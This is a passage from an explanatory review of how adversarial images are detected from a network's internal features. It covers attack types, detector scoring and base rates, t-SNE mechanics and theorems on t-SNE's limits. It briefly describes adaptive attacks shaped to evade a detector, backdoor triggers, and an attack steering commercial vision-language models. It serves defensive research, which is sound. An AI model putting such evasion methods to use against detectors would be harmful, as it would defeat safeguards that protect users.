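# Telling adversarial images from clean ones by their internal features: t-SNE, attribution maps, class distances and neuron analysis

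## Adversarial images, internal features and how a detector is scored

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a computer vision model gives a wrong output for it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values of a panda photograph by less than the eye can see, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. A clean image is one that nobody has altered to mislead the model. Much of the research on telling the two apart uses the numbers that the network computes between the pixels and the answer. Some researchers lay those numbers out as a flat map with a technique called t-SNE. Others measure distances between them, compute attribution maps (scores for how much each pixel or unit contributed to the output), or search for single units with a meaning that a person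 can recognise. All of these methods find differences between clean and adversarial images, but it is harder to establish whether those differences are a reliable sign of attack.

Current systems are still vulnerable to adversarial images. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used subtly altered images to make three commercial vision-language models (GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) describe a scene chosen by the attacker, with success rates of up to 97%.

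### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and then applies a simple non-linear function. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, write this as

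z₀ = x,  zₖ₊₁ = σ(Wₖzₖ + bₖ)

where x is the image, zₖ the output of layer k, Wₖ the weights, bₖ the constants and σ the non-linear function. Convolutional networks, for years the standard design for images, follow the same formula with most of the weights set to zero, since each unit reads only a small patch. The number that a unit outputs for a given image is its activation.

At the end, the network produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the class scores are positive and add up to 1. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

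An image's feature vector at a given layer is the list of that layer's activations, so an image has one feature vector per layer. A vector of 768 numbers fixes a point in a 768-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) builds a detector on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The detector reads 768 numbers at each of three depths in the network and joins them into a single vector of 2,304 numbers.

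Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the images that most strongly activate a single unit share visible properties, such as a rounded stroke in a handwritten digit. But the images that most strongly activate a random direction in the feature space, which mixes many units, looked just as coherent as a group. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations and not in its individual units. This is a reason to work with whole vectors, and any study of meaningful neurons has to account for it.

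### What counts as an attack

The same 2013 paper introduced the term "adversarial examples" to deep learning. For every network and image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a hard-to-see change that made the network misclassify the image. The size of the change does not explain these errors. On handwritten digits with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

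Later studies usually cap the change in advance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts an altered image x′ as adversarial if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original x is at most ε. This limit is called the perturbation budget. The usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers state budgets in fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and change every other value in the image by up to the same amount. Wan and Yang allow 3/255, while *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), which presents another detector that reads intermediate features, allows 8/255. This difference is one reason not to compare their results directly. Carlini and colleagues concede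 that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise enough to test and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder. They need larger changes to the image and succeed less often, according to *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of detectors by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021).

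A handful of named attacks recur in almost every study:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes all pixels in one step, each in the direction that raises the model's error.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of that kind and stays within the budget; the number in a name like PGD-40 is the count of steps.
- DeepFool estimates the smallest change that carries an image across a boundary between classes.
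- The Carlini-Wagner attack, named after its inventors, searches for a small change and a confident wrong answer at the same time.
- AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as beaten on an image if any of them works.

These attacks differ greatly in strength. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM began as a demonstration of a theory and that many defences stop it almost perfectly, so a detection result against FGSM alone is weak evidence that a detector works.

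### Why researchers look between input and output

The pixels barely change and the output changes completely, so something in between must change as well. Every internal diagnostic starts from that observation.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the simplest account of the mechanism, using a unit that multiplies each value in the image by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift raises the sum, which grows by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m the average size of a weight. For a 224-by-224 colour image and a budget of 8/255, the growth is about 4,700 × m. Changing about 4,700 typical pixel values from black to full brightness would have the same effect. Random noise has no such effect because its shifts mostly cancel, which fits the experiment with the digits.

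In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) argue that the budget limits only the change to the pixels, not the change to the features, and that the disturbance grows as it passes through the layers of a deep network. They compared feature maps, the grids of activations that a network computes across a picture, for clean and altered versions of the same image. In one case, the network mistook a digital clock for a space heater. Activations for the clean picture were concentrated on the informative parts, while those for the altered picture also appeared in irrelevant regions. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this noise is easy to see but difficult to measure, especially across different networks.

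The choice of measure matters. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) traces a change to a single pixel through the layers of a network. When measured by the largest differences, the change starts as a dot and strongly affects more than a quarter of the feature map by the last layer, but the average difference stays about the same from layer to layer.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured this growth in *A Few Large Shifts*. At each layer, they took the squared distance between the feature vectors of a clean image and its altered version, divided it by the number of dimensions, and calculated the factor by which it grew from that layer to the next. They compared attacks with harmless alterations of the same images. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, 87.5% of the attacked pairs showed at least one jump beyond the harmless range, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly altered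 pairs. On average, the largest single jump made up about 70% of the total.

### Three uses of an internal difference

Yun and colleagues had the clean original of every altered picture, but a deployed system receives only one picture, so the 87.5% does not measure the share of attacks a detector could catch. Researchers use internal differences for three purposes, and evidence that they serve one purpose does not show that they serve another.

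Explaining an attack afterwards is the easiest task, because the analyst has both versions of the image and can subtract one set of activations from the other. The activations must differ somewhere, since the outputs differ, so what matters is where the difference appears and what it looks like. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of the links between interpretation and attack, note that analysts can use the gradient to find which pixels mattered, and attackers can use the same gradient to choose which way to change them.

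Comparing the robustness of layers, for instance to find the layer at which an attack makes two classes overlap, means averaging over many images. A difference between such averages can be well established but of little use for classifying a single image. Suppose a distance averages 10 on clean images and 12 on adversarial ones, and both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. A thousand images of each kind would be enough to establish the difference, but a threshold that lets 95% of clean images pass would catch only about one adversarial image in eight.

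A detector has to flag a single new image without access to its clean original or correct label. Its designer has to show that the image's activations are unusual for clean images in general, which is a stronger claim than that they have changed. If an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the network classifies it as a cat, its activations must resemble those of clean cat pictures by the time they reach the output, so they may not look unusual there.

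Yun and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. They train small auxiliary networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. They then flag an image as suspicious if its reconstruction error is large and concentrated in a few layers. The paired measurements motivate this score, but its performance must be evaluated in separate detection tests.

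### Scoring a detector

A detector is a rule or model that labels an input adversarial or clean. Most detectors compute a score for each image and flag every image above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under that curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The two bell curves above would give about 0.64.

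The true positive rate depends on which attacks a study counts. Wan and Yang count only attacks that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In their main PGD test, that left 3,066 successful attacks from 5,000 source images.

AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice, and accuracy alone is no better. Carlini and Wagner (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it never flags a clean image, or worthless if it flags many. They ask for at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

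Even a false positive rate of 1% can be far too high if attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 images are adversarial, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 95 attacks but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean images. Under 2% of its 5,090 alarms are correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 1%, with the same true positive rate, still leaves 999 false alarms, and only about 9% of all alarms are correct.

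*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), which deals with AI-generated pictures, gives the general formula. With π for the share of inputs that are adversarial, TPR for the true and FPR for the false positive rate,

share of alarms that are right = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

AUC does not depend on π. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) tabulates hypothetical deployments in which the share of correct alarms varies more than tenfold, while a given detector's AUC would stay the same.

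This arithmetic is why Wan and Yang focus on false positive rates of 0.1% and below. At these rates, a few clean images with unusually high scores determine how many attacks a detector can catch, because any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags every clean image that scores higher. Their detector caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks with 27 false alarms per 100,000 clean images. The strongest rival caught 95.56% with 89 false alarms. If those rates held in the example above, about 79% of their detector's alarms would be correct, compared with about 52% of the rival's.

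Measuring rates this low requires many clean images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a 2% false positive rate but tests on only 100 clean images per dataset, so each false alarm raises the measured rate by one percentage point.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and transfer tests

A detection rate also depends on whether the attacker tried to evade the detector. A fixed attack targets only the model, while an adaptive attack shapes the image to mislead both the model and the detector. Carlini and Wagner describe how to build an adaptive attack by writing a single function that is lowest when the classifier is wrong and the detector treats the image as natural, then running a strong iterative attack on that function. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish attackers who do not know about the detector, those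 who know its type and the features it uses, and those who know it completely.

Carlini and colleagues consider success against fixed attacks necessary but not sufficient, and they consider an evaluation that tests only such attacks to be of very limited use. Wan and Yang's 99.97% is a result against fixed attacks, because the attacks in their comparison optimised only the classifier's error. Vashagh and Razavi-Far evaluate their detector on attacks designed to cause misclassification and evade detection at the same time.

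In a transfer test, researchers try a detector on an attack, dataset or model that they did not use to build it. (An adversarial image is also said to "transfer" when it was made against one model and misleads another.) Changing the model is a severe test for detectors that read activations, because two networks trained for the same task generally arrange their feature spaces differently. Changing the dataset can be just as severe a test, even on clean images. In one of Wan and Yang's comparisons, a rival detector had its threshold set for a 0.5% false positive rate on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but it flagged 57% of clean satellite pictures.

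## What t-SNE pictures of clean and adversarial features show

Feature vectors with 768 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so researchers who want to see how clean and adversarial images lie relative to one another first reduce the vectors to two dimensions. They usually do this with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It maps each vector to a point on a plane and is designed to keep near neighbours close together. The meaning of a gap or an overlap in the plot depends on how t-SNE places the points.

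### How t-SNE builds a map

The calculation starts in the feature space. For each image i, t-SNE centres a bell curve on the feature vector xᵢ and converts the distance to every other image j into a probability, the chance that i would pick j as its neighbour:

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Here ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, and σᵢ is the width of the bell curve. With three other images at distances 1, 2 and 3, and σᵢ = 1, the probabilities are about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

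The user does not set σᵢ directly but chooses a perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the entropy of these probabilities:

Perp(Pᵢ) = 2^H(Pᵢ),  H(Pᵢ) = −Σⱼ pⱼ|ᵢ log₂ pⱼ|ᵢ

Perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours. It is 3 when three other images each have a probability of 1/3, and about 1.7 in the example above. Typical settings run from 5 to 50. For each image, the program searches for the σᵢ that produces the chosen perplexity, so the bell curve is narrow in crowded regions and wide in sparse ones. If all three distances in the example were ten times as long, a σᵢ of 10 would give exactly the same probabilities. An image far from all others therefore gets neighbour probabilities much like those of an image in a crowded region, which makes it harder to see from the map whether adversarial images are outliers.

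Next, t-SNE averages the two directions. With n images, pᵢⱼ = (pⱼ|ᵢ + pᵢ|ⱼ) / 2n. On the map, where yᵢ is the point for image i, similarity follows a different curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This curve has a heavy tail, so it falls off much more slowly than a bell curve. Ignoring the division by the sum, a pair with one hundredth of the maximum similarity sits about 2 units apart under the bell curve exp(−d²) and about 10 units apart under the t-distribution. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the heavy tail because a flat map has too little room for all the points that lie at moderate distances in many dimensions. In ten dimensions, for example, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a flat map only three can. With a bell curve on the map, the points crowd together in the middle and no gaps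 form between clusters. The wide gaps on a t-SNE map therefore come partly from the choice of curve.

Finally, the program moves the points until the map similarities match the feature-space similarities as closely as possible. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two by gradient descent:

C = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

Each pair of points behaves as if joined by a spring that pulls them together when pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ and pushes them apart when it is smaller. Because every term in the objective has pᵢⱼ as a factor, t-SNE penalises separating close neighbours more heavily than placing dissimilar images side by side. In the 2008 experiments, the points started at random near the centre, and the program multiplied every pᵢⱼ by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, which encourages tight, widely separated clusters. Class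 labels don't affect the positions, and researchers add them afterwards as colours.

### Why a map is not a detector

Standard t-SNE places a whole batch at once and doesn't learn a function from feature vectors to map positions. Van der Maaten explains on the web page *t-SNE* that a user therefore cannot add a new test image to an existing map. The user has to rerun t-SNE with the new image included or train a second model to predict map positions. Later software can add new points to a finished map, but a separate rule must still classify each position as "clean" or "adversarial". Repeated runs can also produce different maps, because the optimisation starts at random and has many local solutions.

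Positions on a t-SNE map carry information about the data. When van der Maaten and Hinton gave each of 6,000 handwritten digits the label of its nearest neighbour on the map, 5.13% of the labels were wrong, compared with 5.75% when they found neighbours using the original pixels. However, they tested only digits that had been used to make the map.

The make-up of the batch matters for the same reason. Suppose the perplexity is 50 and a researcher maps 5,000 clean images together with 5,000 adversarial ones. The 50 or so nearest neighbours of an adversarial image can then all be adversarial, and the group can form a separate cluster. If a single adversarial image is mapped with 10,000 clean ones, all its neighbours are clean, so t-SNE pulls it towards them however unusual it is. Published maps nearly always include many adversarial images, although a deployed detector would face a single one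 among many clean images.

### Two networks, layer by layer

The most systematic use of t-SNE on adversarial images comes from Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*. They wanted to find the layer where an attack begins to affect the network's features. Their images came from CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and frogs. They compared two convolutional networks that others had trained without any defence against attacks. WRN-28-10, designed by people, has 28 convolutional layers and classified 94.84% of the clean images correctly. The other network, designed by an evolutionary search program called DENSER, has 10 convolutional layers and classified 93.68% correctly.

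Valentim and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. They ran three variants of Auto-PGD for 100 steps each. Auto-PGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and it is part of AutoAttack. They used two limits on the size of the change, with pixel values between 0 and 1. One let every pixel value change by up to 8/255, and the other capped the Euclidean length of the whole change at 0.5. The first limit allows a larger total change, since changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74. Every attack cut accuracy to below about 0.5%.

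They drew ten random halves of the 10,000 test images, 5,000 in each, and computed a separate map for every half and every layer they inspected, with a perplexity of 50 and 1,500 steps. Each map held the clean images and the altered versions together. Comparing dozens of such maps by eye is impractical, so they defined a score. For each clean image, they measured the map distance to the nearest clean image of a different class. If the altered version lay closer than that, they counted the pair as overlapping. The score for a layer is the share of pairs that overlap:

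score = (number of overlapping pairs) / (number of pairs)

Four invented pairs show how it works.

| Clean image | Map distance to its altered version | Map distance to nearest clean image of another class | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 2 | 5 | yes |
| Cat 2 | 6 | 5 | no |
| Dog 1 | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| Dog 2 | 3 | 8 | yes |

The score is 2/4, or 0.5. Dog 1 moved the least but fails because it sits right beside an image of another class. How close a pair must be to count as overlapping therefore depends on the layer. The two images must lie almost on the same spot in layers where the classes are still mixed, but they can be far apart in layers where the classes form separate clusters.

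In the first layers of both networks, the score was close to 1. In WRN-28-10, it fell sharply in the last of three groups of residual blocks (sets of layers whose input is added to their output). Under the 8/255 budget, it was almost zero everywhere after the first block of that group, and under the 0.5 budget, after the second. In DENSER's network under the 0.5 budget, the score fell most steeply at the last convolutional layer and approached zero only at the activation layer after it. Valentim and colleagues report that Cianfarani and colleagues found a similar decline in 2022 by comparing the feature vectors directly, so the general trend does not depend on t-SNE.

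DENSER's result under the 8/255 budget breaks the pattern. Its score dropped sharply at an early convolutional layer, returned to nearly 1 a few layers later and then fell to zero. The network still misclassified the images, so the disturbance must have persisted in some form through the layers where the score had recovered. A score near 1 means that the map shows no displacement, but the features may still have changed.

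The comparison between the two designs is less certain. Under the 0.5 budget, the score fell below 0.4 and stayed there from the 23rd convolution of WRN-28-10 and only from the last convolution of DENSER's network. The layers from those points on make up over 20% of WRN-28-10 and 10% of DENSER's network. But Valentim and colleagues had only one trained model of each design. They tried to retrain the models and could not reproduce the results of the ready-made WRN-28-10, and they suspect that the way a model learns may matter. The ten random halves don't show whether the difference would hold for other trained models, because they vary the images and not the model, and any two of them share about half their images.

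### Where the adversarial points land

The overlap score shows whether an altered image has moved away from its original, but not where it ended up. An altered dog image counts as "no overlap" whether it sits among clean cat images or in an empty part of the map, but only in the empty part would it look suspicious to someone without the original.

Valentim and colleagues found that clean images clustered by true class at the final layer of DENSER's network, while adversarial images formed clusters of mixed true classes. The pattern was similar for WRN-28-10, but with the adversarial images more scattered. Each mixed cluster probably contains images that the network gives the same wrong label.

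A map in *Vanilla Feature Distillation for Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off in Adversarial Training* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) fits this explanation. They took 500 images from each of five CIFAR-10 classes. The clean images formed five clusters, and PGD versions of the same images formed ten, which is also the number of labels the model can give. They conclude that the model sorts the attacked images into wrong classes. However, they drew the clean and attacked images in separate panels, so we can't tell from the number of clusters whether the attacked images would coincide with clean images of the predicted classes.

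*New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used t-SNE to map images by their features at five depths of a ResNet-34 network. The maps included clean CIFAR-10 frogs, clean birds, and frogs altered with DeepFool until the network classified them as birds. At the last depth, the altered frogs were far from the clean frogs but inseparable from the clean birds. At the earlier depths, they were inseparable from clean images. No single layer's map separated the adversarial images from clean images of both classes.

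Hou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, also found that adversarial images cluster with the wrong classes when a network has learned from clean images only. They then tested three established defences that train the network on attacked images, and the classes still overlapped heavily in the maps of adversarial images. Their own method trains the network to produce features from which a second network cannot tell clean images from attacked ones. Its maps looked alike for clean and attacked images, and Hou and colleagues call the separation between classes almost perfect. However, the same model classified only 71.59% of PGD images correctly on CIFAR-10, which is considerably worse than the map would lead a reader to expect.

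### Unsuccessful attacks as a control group

Successful attacks differ from clean images both in having altered pixels and in being misclassified, so a t-SNE map of the two groups alone doesn't show which difference separates them. Adding failed attacks, which have altered pixels but don't change the model's answer, can show which one it is. The map reflects the misclassification if the failed attacks sit among the clean images, and the alteration if they sit with the successful attacks.

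In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2020) compared t-SNE maps from two models of handwritten digits. They trained the baseline adversarially, on attacked images with their correct labels. On its map, successful attacks were spread broadly and unsuccessful ones mixed with the clean digits. They trained the second model with two additional penalties. One pulls each altered image towards its clean original in an intermediate layer, and the other draws images of the same class together while pushing different classes apart. On this model's map, successful attacks gathered in sparsely populated regions, and unsuccessful attacks were also separate from the clean digits.

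The position of an attacked image thus depends on both the attack and the model's training. Most attacks failed in a test with a budget of 0.325 on pixel values from 0 to 1, where the baseline still classified 88% of attacked digits correctly and the second model 95%.

The separation in the second map is puzzling because one of the penalties is meant to bring altered images close to their originals. The penalty may have been too weak to do so in that layer, or the distances may have shrunk and t-SNE turned a small but consistent shift into a visible gap. The map doesn't show which happened. Bui and colleagues suggest that the separation could be used for detection, though their experiments measure classification accuracy rather than detection. They also added the entropy of the model's class scores as a third axis, and on the second model both kinds of attacked image differed from clean ones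 in entropy. Entropy, unlike a position on the map, can be computed for a single new image.

### Putting a number on the picture

Wang and colleagues went further than visual inspection and measured how far the adversarial and clean clusters overlap. They used the Bhattacharyya distance, which for two distributions p and q is

D = −ln ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx

The distance is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as their overlap shrinks. For the two bell curves in the previous section, with means of 10 and 12 and a standard deviation of 4, it is about 0.03. When DeepFool attacked the ResNet-34 classifier, the distance was near zero at the first of the five depths and grew steadily towards the last.

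The first layers do contain signs of the attack, even though t-SNE doesn't show them. Wang and colleagues built a detector that converts the feature maps from several depths into a sequence of vectors and passes them to a small network of a kind others developed to classify sentences as positive or negative. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, the detector reached an AUC of 0.950 when trained on the unprocessed image alone, 0.954 on the first depth alone, 0.977 on the last depth alone, and 0.994 on all five depths. A trained detector can pick up a faint, systematic pattern that t-SNE misses, because t-SNE tries only to preserve which images are nearest neighbours and the pattern has almost no influence on that.

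Greater depth did not always improve detection, either. Against AutoAttack with a budget of 0.02, the last of the five depths gave the lowest AUC, 0.947, while the first gave 0.999. Only the DeepFool figures support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that detection relies mainly on the later layers. All the figures come from tests against fixed attacks of the kind the detector had trained on.

Wang and colleagues also made t-SNE plots of the vectors inside their detector. The altered frogs were separate from both frogs and birds at every depth except the last. This is much less surprising, because they had trained those vectors to tell adversarial images from clean ones.

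### Opposite readings of the same maps

A t-SNE map can be badly misread when no measurement accompanies it. In *Salient Feature Extractor for Adversarial Defense on Deep Neural Networks*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared a t-SNE map of clean handwritten digits with maps for three attacks. They write that the attacks break up the classes while "cutting down the distance between different classes", but in the next sentence they write that all the attacks fool the model by "increasing the distance between classes".

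The second statement is probably a mistake, because Chen and colleagues later return to the first reading, and their separate measurements of feature distances, taken with other attacks, also show a decrease. The maps could not have revealed the mistake. As van der Maaten explains, t-SNE preserves probabilities rather than distances, so the gap between two clusters on one map doesn't measure how far apart the classes are, and comparing it with the gap on another map is even less meaningful.

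### Maps in work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to use t-SNE in this way, often to explain why an attack or a defence works. *AdvSerial* (2026) presents an attack on cameras that detect pedestrians. Its t-SNE map covers 1,050 real photographs, 525 with an adversarial texture and 525 without, and uses features from just before the final stage of the detection model YOLO-v5. The points group by scene. In some scenes the clean and attacked photographs nearly coincide, and in others they separate clearly. With only clean and attacked photographs to compare, the map cannot show whether the separation comes from the attack or would appear with any unfamiliar texture. The model's output is easier to interpret. Its average confidence that a person was present fell from 84% to 39%, and 392 of the 525 attacked photographs dropped below the detection threshold.

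*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) studies models that distinguish real pictures from AI-generated ones. When an attack succeeds, many of the altered generated pictures are scattered inside the cluster of real pictures on the t-SNE map, much like the altered frogs among the birds. Adding statistics about the pictures' frequency content separates the two groups again. The attacked pictures therefore still differed from real ones in a way the original features did not capture.

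*SABRE-FL* (2025) studies backdoors, a different threat in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that a hidden trigger in a picture produces a wrong answer. On a map of CLIP features for pictures of everyday objects, clean pictures and pictures with the trigger form two clearly separate groups, and the paper presents this as the reason its detector works. A shared trigger may well shift the features of every picture in a similar direction, which would make separate groups more likely than with ordinary adversarial images, where the attacker computes a new change for each picture. Even so, the map is weak evidence of a wide gap in the features, because *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce the same map as data with strong ones.

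## What theory and simulation say a t-SNE picture can prove

The first theorems about t-SNE clusters prove that if the data contain well-separated clusters, the map will show them. Someone looking at a t-SNE map relies on the converse when they infer clusters in the features from clusters in the map.

### From clusters in the data to clusters on the map

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase in which the program multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant. They treat a group of m points, out of n in total, as a cluster if every two of its points satisfy

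pᵢⱼ ≥ 1 / (10·n·m)

With a suitable step size, the points of such a cluster contract exponentially fast into a small ball on the map. The less similar the cluster is to outside points, the smaller the ball. The usual software settings give a suitable step size for up to roughly 20,000 points.

Two clusters could contract onto the same spot, which would make the map unreadable. Linderman and Steinerberger argue that this is extremely unlikely from a random start, but they do not prove it. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) proves it under stricter conditions by tracking the centre of each cluster. Each cluster must be roughly spherical, with a typical squared distance b between its points. Points in different clusters must have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two b values, where γ describes how much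 the distances within a cluster vary. With γ = 0.1 and 10,000 images, they must be at least about 1.4 times the typical within-cluster distance apart. The map then shows every cluster with high probability, meaning that two points in the same cluster are at most half as far from each other as from any point outside it.

Real data rarely meet these conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked seven datasets, two of them synthetic, and found that all seven violated the separation condition at every value of γ they tried. They also found five real datasets with clear groups of mutually similar points for which t-SNE showed no major clusters. On three of these, changing the perplexity from 10 to 150 did not help. Better optimisation programs often reached a lower value of t-SNE's objective, but the clusters stayed hidden. A rival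 method revealed them in an arrangement with a higher, and so worse, value of that objective, which suggests that the objective itself is the cause.

### The same map from much weaker clusters

Even where these theorems apply, they do not say how strongly clustered the data behind a given map are. Bergam and colleagues studied that question with the silhouette score, which compares two averages for each point i. One, a(i), is its average distance to the other points of its own cluster, and the other, b(i), is its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster:

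s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

A dataset's score is the average of the scores of all its points. A score near 1 means compact clusters that are far apart, a score near 0 means hardly any separation, and a negative score means the clusters overlap.

If four points form two pairs, with a distance of 1 within each pair and 3 between the pairs, then every point has a = 1 and b = 3, and the silhouette is 2/3. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes the squared distances from 1 and 9 to 100 and 108, so all four points are almost equally far apart.

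| | Distance within a pair | Distance between pairs | Silhouette | Neighbour probabilities of each point (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 |
| After adding 99 | 10 | 10.39 | 0.04 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 |

The probabilities are the same because adding a constant C to a squared distance d² only multiplies the bell curve by a fixed factor:

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

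That factor appears in the numerator of pⱼ|ᵢ and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels for every σ. The search for the right perplexity therefore ends at the same σ. All later steps use only these probabilities, so t-SNE produces the same map from the same starting positions.

We can construct points with the new distances by giving each of the four points its own extra coordinate, which is about 7.04 (the square root of 49.5) for that point and zero for the other three. Any two points then differ in two of the extra coordinates, and each difference adds 49.5 to their squared distance, for a total of 99.

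t-SNE also ignores a uniform rescaling of all distances. By combining the two operations, Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered dataset has counterparts with any chosen fraction of its silhouette score and exactly the same possible maps, at every perplexity. They built such a counterpart for measurements of 2,638 blood cells. The two maps were almost indistinguishable, although the clusters in the counterpart were much less separated. This does not contradict Linderman and Steinerberger, whose definition of a cluster depends only on the values pᵢⱼ. The original and its counterpart share those values, so both count as clustered.

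The addition does not change the order of the distances. Each of the four points still has its partner as its nearest neighbour, and the map shows this correctly, but a reader cannot tell from the map whether the partner is closer by a factor of three or by 4%. A detector could still work even when the silhouette is low, because the new data include the original coordinates, and a rule that uses only those would separate the two pairs as well as before.

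### Small changes that rearrange the map

Because t-SNE removes the common part of all distances, small differences determine the whole map when points are nearly equidistant. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any two maps t-SNE can produce from n points at a given perplexity, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In their demonstration, they started with 200 points all at distance 1 from one another, and changing the squared distances by about 1% was enough to produce strikingly different maps. Such data are artificial, but high-dimensional data often come close to being equidistant, since the distances between random points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows.

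In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) prove that for exactly equidistant points, the t-SNE objective reaches its best value when all points are on the same spot. They suggest that t-SNE may often produce useful maps because it stops at a good local solution. The theorem of Arora and colleagues describes the map directly after early exaggeration, which differed considerably from the finished map in Li and Mossel's experiments.

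Adding a single point can change a t-SNE picture. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clearly. They then added one point at the mean of all the others, and the clusters broke up in the plot. The added point barely affected a plot made by principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the directions in which they vary most.

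The effect occurs because points in a high-dimensional cluster typically lie closer to its centre than to each other. If a cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions, a typical point is about 45 units from the centre but about 63 from another point. When the two clusters are not too far apart, the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others and draws them towards itself. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. In a collection of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 points of a similar kind could halve the map's silhouette score.

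This complicates a common comparison in work on adversarial images, in which a researcher maps the clean images alone and then again together with attacked ones. The clean images may move between the two maps even though their features are the same.

### How far away an outlier can appear

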